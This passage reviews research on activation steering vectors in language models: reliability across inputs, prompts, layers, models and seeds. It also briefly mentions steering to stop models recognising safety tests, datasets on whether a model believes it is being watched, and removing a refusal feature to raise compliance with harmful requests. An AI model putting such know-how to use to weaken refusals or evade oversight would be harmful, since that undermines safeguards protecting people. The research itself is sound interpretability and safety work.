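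This is the best evidence of natural use in this literature, but the training produced the mechanism. The same edit did no better than chance in the original model and in one trained to give only the final answer. It also worked in Mistral 7B after the same training. When Qwen wrote the intermediate states itself, the edit set the next bit in 90% of cases in D8 but only 66% in Q8, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

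Producing the intended output isn't enough to show that the model itself uses a steering direction. On the Q8 task, a more conventional steering vector produced the intended next bit on 64% of held-out examples, not far below the register edit's 80%. But the two edits had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the register's subspace.

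### Steering at the size of natural changes

Shih and colleagues then looked at whether the model itself uses function vectors in ordinary language tasks. To build one, they gave the model ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They selected the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 such prompts. They tested the vector by adding it at the last token of prompts with the same examples but shuffled answers.

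If the vector recreates the activation that the model itself produces when the examples are correct, then transplanting that activation at the same layer should produce the right answer. The vector should also produce the right answer when scaled to the size of the natural change between shuffled and correct examples. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the gain from a reference intervention, which replaces the last token's activation at every remaining layer and gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models.

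| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Activation from the correct examples | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Same prompt's natural change, at the vector's full length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, at the vector's full length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
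| Vector for another task, at equal length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, at equal length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. Patching in the natural activation and using the vector at natural length each gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The last four rows complete the earlier comparison at equal length. The effect was selective in Llama but not in Qwen. In Qwen, even the natural changes worked at least as well as the past-tense vector once they were lengthened.

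The choice of layers may explain why neither prediction held. The researchers added the vectors after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 and layer 13, respectively. The natural activation at the earlier layer can't contain the output of those later heads. The experiment shows that early steering doesn't restore the model's normal activation at that layer. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same direction in the later layers, where those heads write it.

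Two further experiments make other simple explanations less likely. In one, the researchers added a vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract it, so the model doesn't quickly turn the vector into a lasting representation of the task. In the other, they changed which arbitrary label stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not, so the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer".

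The main comparison covers only two model-task pairs, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well on them. The pairs differ in model, task, layer and steering strength, so the results don't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen. The one-layer patch also didn't change the activations at earlier tokens, which still came from the prompt with shuffled examples, and the model may represent the task at those tokens.

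## Stability across inputs, prompts, layers and models

A steering vector can raise the average behaviour score while lowering the score on many individual inputs. Measuring the effect on each input separately reveals these failures. Researchers also need to know whether the effect holds for a different prompt, layer or model.

### A slope for each input

To measure steerability on one input, we run the model at several strengths α, record the behaviour score s(α) each time, and fit a straight line by least squares. If the strengths are symmetric around zero, the line's slope is

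slope = Σ α s(α) / Σ α²

If an input scores −1, 0.5 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, its slope is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. An input that scores 2, 1.5 and 1 at the same strengths has a slope of (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, so it is anti-steerable.

The slope of the average score equals the average of the individual slopes, so it doesn't show their spread. Ten inputs with a slope of 1 have an average slope of 1, but so do six inputs with a slope of 3 and four with a slope of −2. In the second case, 40% of the inputs are anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves them the wrong way. A report should give the spread of the slopes and the share of anti-steerable inputs along with the average.

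The anti-steerable share averages one half over many random vectors, because replacing v with −v reverses every slope and both are equally likely draws. A share near 50% is therefore no better than that of a vector unrelated to the behaviour, on average. The size of the slopes matters too, because a slope of −0.5 won't change the model's answer if the score starts at 5.

### The first per-input results

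Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse steerability input by input. They built CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat from 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to power. They tested seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and at each one measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

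Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain this, because the best layer was nearly the same for most datasets and rarely changed when the researchers repeated the search on the worst-performing ones.

Part of the variation came from the answer options. The same vector often had a larger effect when a particular letter stood for the behaviour, even though the researchers had randomised the letters, which should have cancelled their contribution to the mean difference. The letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier.

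A bias like this can produce a large anti-steerable share by itself. Suppose a vector raises the score by 1 through the intended behaviour and also pushes towards B by 2. The slope is 3 when B shows the behaviour and −1 when A does. If the inputs are split evenly between the two cases, the average slope is 1, which looks like a modest success even though half of the inputs move the wrong way. Sorting the existing results by letter can reveal this bias, without reassigning the letters' meanings as the earlier test did. In many datasets, though, the answer options left most of the variation unexplained.

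Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts. For a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are watching it, they added a sentence to the user's message or the system message saying that the model was or wasn't being watched. They applied vectors from one kind of prompt to another, after matching the vectors' lengths. Datasets with larger slopes under the original prompts tended to have larger slopes under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But the slopes were smaller on average, especially in Qwen, and some vectors that had worked well had much weaker effects. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, because it depends only on the order of the datasets.

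### Seven ways to write the prompts

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prompts for the contrast pairs could make steering more reliable, using 36 datasets of the same kind in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts varied in whether they already contained the answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and included five worked examples. This gives eight combinations, but only seven are usable, because without any of the three the positive and negative prompts would be identical.

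In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, all seven prompt types raised the average score over the 36 datasets, and none was clearly best. At strength 1, steering lowered the score on about a third of the inputs. This share varied more between datasets (3% to 50%) than between prompt types (29% to 43%). For the six least steerable datasets, some prompt types lowered the average score.

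The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The different prompt types nevertheless tended to produce effective vectors for the same datasets, and the correlation between their effects across datasets exceeded 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Across individual inputs, the correlations were much lower and sometimes negative, so whether an input is anti-steerable depends on the vector as well as the input.

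### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the activations that could explain why some datasets are easier to steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference dᵢ and the steering vector v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

For the three differences used throughout, (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 3), v is (2, 1). Their cosines with v are 1, 0.60 and 0.87, so the agreement is 0.82. The differences (2, 5), (2, −5) and (2, 3) also give v = (2, 1), but their cosines with it are 0.75, −0.08 and 0.87, so the agreement is 0.51. The same steering vector therefore describes the individual pairs much less well in the second case.

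The second property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. Each activation's dot product with v, divided by v's length, gives its position along the vector. The discriminability index is the distance between the two average positions divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. If the positive activations lie at 4, 5 and 6 and the negative ones at 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 3 apart, both variances are 2/3, and d′ is 3.7. If they lie at 1, 5 and 9 and at −2, 2 and 6, the averages are still 3 apart, but the variances are 10.7 and d′ is 0.92.

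In the last example, every pair moves by exactly 3 along the vector. If the activations vary only along that line, the agreement is a perfect 1 even though d′ is low, because agreement depends on how the examples are paired, while d′ compares the two classes as a whole.

Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The measured separation depends on the direction used. In the thesis, the two classes clearly overlapped along the mean difference for datasets that steered badly. The Fisher direction and a trained classifier separated the classes almost completely even in these datasets, although d′ was still lower than for datasets that steered well.

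Closer agreement between the activation differences of individual prompt pairs does not necessarily improve steering. Prompts with instructions or worked examples produced differences that agreed more closely across pairs, but the resulting vectors worked no better than the others. Perhaps adding the same instruction to every positive prompt adds nearly the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference controls the behaviour. Agreement is more useful for comparing datasets that share a prompt format than for choosing between formats.

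### The signatures study

The results in Llama 2 might not have held for other models. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (September 2026) tested four measures on 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They built a vector at each layer from half the examples and measured its slope on the other half.

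Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. For example, if the mean difference is (2, 1) and each class has variances of 1 and 4 along the two coordinates, the squared length is 5 and the total variance is 10 (5 from each class), so the ratio is 0.5. Unlike d′, which uses only the variance along the vector, this ratio includes the variance in every direction. The other three measures were directional agreement, manifold capacity (roughly, how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two classes) and the intrinsic dimension of the pair differences, which estimates how many independent ways they vary.

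The table gives correlations with the slope. The last two columns pool the models.

| Measure | Range over six models | Comparing layers within a dataset | Comparing datasets at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

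The two simplest measures predicted steering best. To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the target feature. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This makes it plausible that the ratio predicts steering because it reflects how accurately the mean difference estimates the feature's direction, but nobody knows the true direction in a real model.

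Vector length may account for some of the correlation. A strength of 1 adds the vector at its original length, so if the model's response is linear, doubling the length doubles the slope. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with length. On the personality datasets, squared length alone had linear correlations with the slope of 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the full signal-to-noise ratio still had correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 with the slope in the Llama models, and directional agreement doesn't depend on length.

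This may also help to explain an apparently contradictory result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that separation did not predict success (correlation −0.045). Bas and Novak measured separation as the size of the gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread. In the same model, Bhattarai and Alhanai also found almost no linear correlation between the size of the gap and the slope on the personality datasets. But their rank correlation was 0.49, compared with −0.12 in Bas and Novak's tests, so the failure to divide by the spread explains at most part of the contradiction. The two studies also measured success differently. Bas and Novak had a language model rate free text, and nobody has shown that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts those ratings.

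In the free-text tests, how well steering worked depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, perhaps because a fixed vector can't supply the biographical details needed for a convincing imitation.

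### Choosing a layer in advance

The signatures study gives some support for using separation to choose a layer. Within a dataset, layers with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have larger slopes. But the pooled rank correlation was only 0.56, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test how much of the best layer's effect the highest-ratio layer produces. Their measures can narrow the search, but researchers still have to confirm the choice by steering.

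*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested such a rule using the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activation to logits at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first at that earlier layer, and computing it requires no training or steering.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest share gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five kinds of task, including arithmetic and sequence completion. For geography, the highest share was at layer 25 but the best layer was 22, and steering at layer 25 gave only 0.1% of the best effect. In a demonstration, adding a "Paris" direction at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding it at the middle layer had no effect.

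A trained classifier would not have helped choose the layer to steer, because its accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

The logit lens suits steering towards one particular next token, but it would be a poor guide to the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied. They found layer 14 best for many datasets in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whereas in Billa's tests the logit lens scored zero on all five tasks up to layer 15. The tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but a researcher who used the lens to choose a layer for steering a personality trait could easily reject the best one.

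### Differences between models

Datasets that are easy to steer in one model are often easy to steer in another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the slopes in their two main models, which fell to 0.59 under changed prompts. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so steering could still be far weaker in one model than in the other.

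*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such differences can be. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test CAA. Two of its methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. One adds a function vector, built from the outputs of selected attention heads. The other replaces an activation with a task vector, which is the activation from a prompt that contains the examples. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capital cities and translation.

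The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least the stated share of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

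Even the better rows overstate performance. For function vectors, the researchers tried 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer on 50 word pairs, then reported the best result on those same pairs. Some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely with both model and task. Additional training after pretraining helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural cause of the differences between models, such as the number of layers or attention heads, and found no clear pattern. A method's success in two or three models is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

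### Will larger models resist steering?

The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that the useful range of steering strengths may shrink as models improve. If steering is too weak, the model recovers and answers as usual, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. If these two limits meet, no strength works. The author is particularly concerned about plans to use steering to stop models from recognising safety tests.

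In one test, Gemma 3 models of different sizes were steered with a vector built from the words "owl" and "hawk" and asked what type of bird a caracara is (the correct answer is a falcon). In the smaller models, some steering strengths produced the answer "owl" without much damage to performance on five coding questions. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more factual questions, tried only in the three smaller models, the range of strengths that produced a wrong answer without much damage also narrowed as model size increased.

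*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied CAA to refusal in three sizes of Llama 2 and found that the largest change in refusals from steering was smaller in larger models. The paper suggests that the additional computation after the steered layer weakens the vector's effect.

Other results suggest instead that steering can work better in larger models. Billa found that as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect roughly tripled, with little change beyond 2.8 billion. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested. In the earlier comparison of faithfulness vectors, steering had almost no effect in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and its largest effect in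 the 12-billion-parameter one. Billa also cites work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, which found directions for 171 emotion concepts with causal effects on the model's behaviour.

The essay's author suggests that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, making it hard for a single vector to override a fact they know well. This would reconcile many of these results. It would also make false facts unusually hard to induce by steering, so the difficulty would be weak evidence about steering tone or personality. It doesn't explain the refusal result in Llama 2. One reader reported that a more elaborate method, which steers through the structure of the weights, showed no clear decline with model size up to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

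I think the evidence supports the claim that some model families resist some kinds of steering, but not yet a general law. A better test would use many behaviours, tune the layer and strength separately for each model, and compare the largest effect in each model under the same limit on lost ability.

### Checks before any steering

A researcher who has recorded the activations for a set of contrast pairs can calculate directional agreement, d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio at every layer without running the model again. Low values are a reason to improve the data or split the behaviour into narrower ones before using compute to search for steering strengths.

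Tan and colleagues also compared the model's average unsteered score under the prompts used to build a vector with its average unsteered score under a second set of prompts, where they applied the vector. When the gap was larger, the transferred vector tended to achieve less of the effect of a vector built from the second set. The correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but the pattern is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model where it behaves differently from usual.

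Steering can also have little effect because the target is already likely without it. One of Billa's vectors correctly favoured the word "she" but barely raised its probability, which Billa attributes to that probability already being about 0.4. For single-token targets, Billa suggests not attempting mean-difference steering if the logit lens gives the target a probability below 5% at every layer, and treating a peak above 10% as promising. These thresholds come from small models and may need adjusting for larger ones.

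All of these checks predict the average effect or, at best, the share of anti-steerable inputs in a dataset, but not on which inputs the vector will have the opposite effect. Finding those still requires steering the model on held-out inputs and fitting a slope to each.

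## Stability across random seeds and construction methods

A researcher who rebuilds a steering vector with a new random seed needs to measure both its direction and its effect on behaviour, because either may change while the other stays nearly the same. Suppose a model's later layers respond only to the second of two coordinates. The vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) then have identical effects even though their cosine similarity is −0.8, while (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite effects even though theirs is 0.98.

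### What the seed changes

When a steering vector is computed as a mean difference, the random seed determines which contrast pairs are averaged and, if the model generates its own examples, which texts it produces. The same examples always give the same vector, because the squared error that the mean difference minimises has a single minimum.

We can estimate how much the choice of pairs matters. Let m be the mean difference over an unlimited supply of pairs, and let T be the total variance of the individual differences, summed over all coordinates. A vector built from n pairs equals m plus noise with an average squared length of T/n. In thousands of dimensions, this noise is usually almost perpendicular to m and to the noise from another sample. If q = T/(n|m|²), the vector's cosine with m is about

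1/√(1 + q)

and the cosine between two vectors built from separate samples is about

1/(1 + q)

If T is 25 times |m|², 100 pairs give cosines of 0.89 and 0.80, while 400 pairs give 0.97 and 0.94.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis, measured this convergence on 36 datasets. At each sample size, Braun drew 25 random subsets of pairs and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and Braun suggests that about 150 pairs are enough. These figures somewhat overstate how closely vectors from two separate samples of the same size would agree, because the 500 pairs include each subset.

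*CircuitSteer* (2026) tests whether both the vectors and their effects on behaviour are stable. It finds links between sparse-autoencoder features at different layers, then averages the linked features to make a vector for each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors made from two separate samples of contrast examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Their effects were also similar, reducing toxicity by 0.175 ± 0.011 and sycophancy by 0.073 ± 0.003. The links were less stable. About 77% of the toxicity links and 58% of the sycophancy links found in either sample appeared in both. The vector and its effect can thus be more reproducible than the explanation of where the vector came from, though two samples are too few to measure the variation precisely.

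High agreement between samples shows only that there is little noise, because a confound such as the answer letter appears in every sample.

In optimisation, the seed also sets the starting vector, the order of the examples and any random choices in the objective, such as BiPO's sign or the solutions a model samples during reinforcement learning. The starting vector can still affect the result after training has converged. Suppose the loss depends only on the second coordinate and is lowest when that coordinate is 2. Gradient descent leaves the first coordinate unchanged, so it ends at (1, 2) from (1, 0) and at (−1, 2) from (−1, 0). Both vectors minimise the loss, but their cosine similarity is 0.6.

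Starting the vector from zero removes this trace, and penalising the vector's length makes the trace smaller. Neither method guarantees a unique result in a real network, where the gradient changes as the vector grows and training may reach different solutions.

### Fine-tuning that acts like one vector

Fine-tuned models can sometimes use information that their training data implied but never stated, an ability called out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model trained on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name may later be able to describe the function in words. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) traced several cases of this in Gemma 3 12B to something much like a steering vector.

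One study fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA and recorded what the LoRA added to that layer's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the fine-tuning had in effect learned one direction. Adding that direction as a fixed vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed to generalise.

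The direction was much less consistent between training runs. For one function, five vectors trained with different seeds had low cosines with one another. The trained vectors also had low cosines with an obvious alternative, the mean difference, which is the average activation for the function's real name minus the average for its code name. The mean difference worked well at early layers too. A trained vector was no closer to the mean difference for its own function than to those for other functions.

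Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the model already represents the concept, and that both LoRA and direct training find this representation. The low cosines make it unlikely that training finds one particular vector for the concept, but the different vectors could still activate the same later computation. The seed comparison gives only cosines, and we would also need each run's accuracy to establish that the behaviour was equally stable. The researchers added the vectors before a normalisation step that rescales each coordinate separately, so the resulting changes in the residual stream may be more or less alike than the vectors themselves.

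Vectors built by different methods can also point in very different directions. In the faithfulness experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found near-zero cosine similarities between mean-difference vectors and optimised vectors.

### More than 800 perpendicular vectors

Sinii and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors, each of which made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write computer code. Each of the model's activations has 2,048 numbers. The search started from a MELBO vector at layer 8 and trained new vectors to reproduce that vector's average effect on the activations at layer 16, while keeping each one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Most of the steered outputs were in Python, with some in other languages such as JavaScript. The effect also appeared on prompts not used in the search.

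If one "true" direction for writing code exists, how close to it can all these vectors be? Let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular vectors of length 1, let d be any other vector of length 1, and let cᵢ = uᵢ·d be the cosines. Remove from d its component along each uᵢ:

r = d − Σ cᵢuᵢ

Because the uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, the squared length of what remains is

|r|² = 1 − 2Σ cᵢ² + Σ cᵢ² = 1 − Σ cᵢ²

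A squared length can't be negative, so Σ cᵢ² ≤ 1. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so the average absolute value of the cosines can't exceed the square root of that, about 0.035. At most 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 or more with d.

This rules out that the 800 vectors are all rough copies of one direction, but not quite that they all work through one direction, because they were long. The original vector had length 7, while the later ones were around 20 long and stopped producing code when scaled down to 7. A vector of length 20 whose cosine with d is 0.035 still has a component of 0.7 along d.

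If that component were enough to make the model write code, a vector of length 0.7 along d, a tenth of the original vector's length, should work by itself. About one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also work, because random cosines in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022, which would give about that many a component of at least 0.7 along d. Both predictions would be easy to test, and the second could be tested without knowing d.

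If the vectors produced the code only through their component along d, their average should also produce it, because averaging the 20 vectors preserves the mean of that component while largely cancelling the perpendicular parts. The average did not produce the code, but averages rescaled to roughly the length of the individual vectors did. This is some evidence that the model's response depends on more than a linear readout along one direction.

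The model may represent code in many ways, or long vectors may push it into unusual states that happen to produce code. The search selected vectors for matching one effect at layer 16, so similar behaviour on the training prompt is expected. The number of vectors it found and their success on other prompts are more informative.

### Perpendicular vectors trained in succession

A similar search can work for reasoning tasks. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, first used reinforcement learning to improve a model, then trained sets of steering vectors that made the original model imitate the improved one. Each set had one vector for each layer from 5 to 20. After training a set, they froze it and trained another from scratch, keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones at the same layer. They tested each set alone.

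In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first set scored 67.5% on science questions and the eighth scored 62.0%. Later sets generally did worse, and the decline was steeper in smaller models. The first solution was the best, but others also worked. But by the bound above, eight perpendicular vectors can have an average cosine of up to 0.35 with a common direction, so they are much weaker evidence against a shared direction than 800 would be.

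Training did not work in every subspace. When Cai and colleagues restricted the vectors to the 30% of principal components along which activations vary most, accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The successful vectors had 1% to 2% of their squared length in the top 10% of components, compared with the 10% expected of random vectors.

The researchers also found signs of a reproducible direction when they changed how they trained the improved model and whether the imitation used text from that model or from the steered model. Vectors from the same position in the sequence were more alike across these changes than vectors from different positions. Across six pairings of science topics, more closely aligned vectors transferred better from one topic to the other (R² = 0.91). The researchers varied the training method but not the random seed, and six pairings are a small sample. Still, the results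 suggest that a high cosine can be informative, even though a low one doesn't prove that two vectors work differently.

Training doesn't always find equally good alternatives. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, the perpendicular vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained performed worse than the originals.

They also averaged the change that each of several vectors, trained separately at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, caused in the network's final activations. Except for the last layer's vector, these changes had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, although the early vectors' effects had been nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Different vectors can therefore cause similar changes near the output, which comparing the vectors alone would not show.

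### Does behaviour identify a direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Their argument relies on the null space of J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits. Any vector u in this space satisfies Ju = 0, so adding it to a small edit does not change the output. The algebra is sound, but their experiments leave doubt about how far it applies to real steering vectors.

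The matrix J depends on the prompt, so u has to be in its null space for every prompt of interest. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the output depends on the first two for one prompt and the last two for another. Each prompt has a null direction, but no nonzero vector is null for both. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that prompts share a null space. They record activations on 200 prompts and treat directions along which the activations vary little as having no effect on the output, rather than calculating the null space from J.

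This method would find a large null space in almost any large model. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B would appear inactive. Steering along a direction in which activations vary little also doesn't necessarily have a small effect, since the vectors that Cai and colleagues trained worked mainly through such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of null space are the same.

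The length of the random perpendicular vector added to the mean difference also matters. In the main tests, it was 1, while the mean difference kept its natural length. If that natural length were 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with the mean difference, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

In a separate test, they scaled the perpendicular vector to the same length as the mean difference. Adding it changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the mean difference did, so it clearly had an effect. They point out that replacing the mean difference with a random vector changed the logits even more, but replacement removes one vector as well as adding another. For formality in Llama, the mean difference moved the logits by 119 and the added perpendicular vector moved them by 64. If these changes are perpendicular, replacement should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or 135, and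 the measured value was 137. The larger change is what geometry predicts, so it is not evidence that the vectors are equivalent.

The tests also don't show whether the original vector changed the behaviour at all. They compared one steered condition with another and counted the two as equivalent if Cohen's d, the difference between their average scores divided by the scores' typical spread, was below 0.2. Two vectors that both failed to change the score would therefore pass. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave a Cohen's d of only 0.19 in Llama. Perhaps neither had much effect on sentiment, which is a simpler explanation than that both produced the same sentiment in different ways. The changes in the logits don't show which explanation is right, because logits can change without changing the sentiment score.

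The null-space argument can't fully explain the code vectors either. If 800 perpendicular vectors had exactly the same linear effect, they would all share the same component outside the null space. For vectors of length 20, the cosine bound limits that component to a length of 0.7. Averaging the vectors would preserve it, so the plain average should have produced code.

The retrained vectors and the perpendicular searches are better evidence that behaviour doesn't determine a unique direction. A mean difference is still not arbitrary, because the contrast pairs define it regardless of the model's output. For optimised vectors, choosing the shortest one that works removes the ambiguity in the linear case, because among all vectors with the same Jv, only the shortest has no component in the null space of J.

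### Several concepts in one mean difference

A mean difference can be stable and still combine several concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, separated such combinations in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each token activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 features to reconstruct each difference from about four of them.

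One mean difference was taken between answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions. At one layer of Qwen, the method separated it into features for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To check how consistent the effects were, the researchers steered answers to 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept added to each answer. Across the four combinations of model and layer, the average similarity between these descriptions was 0.14 to 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate features.

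Part of this improvement came from language-model judges discarding unclear and overlapping features. Random individual differences also became more consistent after this selection. Training the autoencoder with a second seed gave similar but not identical concepts, so the separation isn't unique.

A mean difference can include features that oppose the behaviour it is meant to represent. For example, the vector for unsafe answers included features for rejecting requests. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of these features at the middle layer of Qwen, the model's score for complying with harmful requests (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.06 to 0.35. At the later layer of Llama, the score barely changed.

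If a steering vector mixes several concepts, resampling pairs from one dataset would probably not reveal this, because each sample contains the concepts in roughly the same proportions. A medical dataset with a larger share of questions about treatment could give a noticeably different vector. Researchers should therefore also rebuild the vector from a different source of examples.

Optimisation can find a region of effective directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect one another.

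### How to report seed stability

A report on seed stability should cover both behaviour and direction:

1. Fix the layer, token positions, steering strength and test inputs before repeating the construction.
2. Build at least five vectors. For mean differences, use samples of pairs that don't overlap. For optimised vectors, change the starting vector and the data order, separately at first and then together.
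3. Rescale the vectors to the same length, and report the off-target KL of each.
4. Compare each vector with no steering on the same held-out inputs. Report every effect as well as the average and standard deviation.
5. Correlate the slopes on individual inputs between runs, because two vectors with the same average effect may work on different inputs.
6. Report every pairwise cosine. For comparison, random directions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.016 for activations of 4,096 numbers.
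7. Compare the average changes that the vectors cause at the last layer, in case different directions lead to the same later activations.
8. Repeat the process with examples from another source and, if possible, with another construction method.

The ten pairwise cosines among five vectors aren't independent, because each vector contributes to four of them. The table shows how to interpret the main combinations.

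| Effect across seeds | Cosines across seeds | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | High | The method reliably finds this direction, but it may still contain a confound |
| Similar | Low | The method reliably produces the behaviour, but no single vector is "the" direction for it |
| Different | High | Small differences between the vectors matter, or the behaviour test is too noisy |
| Different | Low | The construction is unreliable and may need more pairs or better training |

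For example, five vectors might each raise the behaviour score by 0.21 to 0.25 and have pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.08. These results would support a claim about the training method's effect on behaviour, but not a claim that any one of the vectors is the model's direction for that behaviour.
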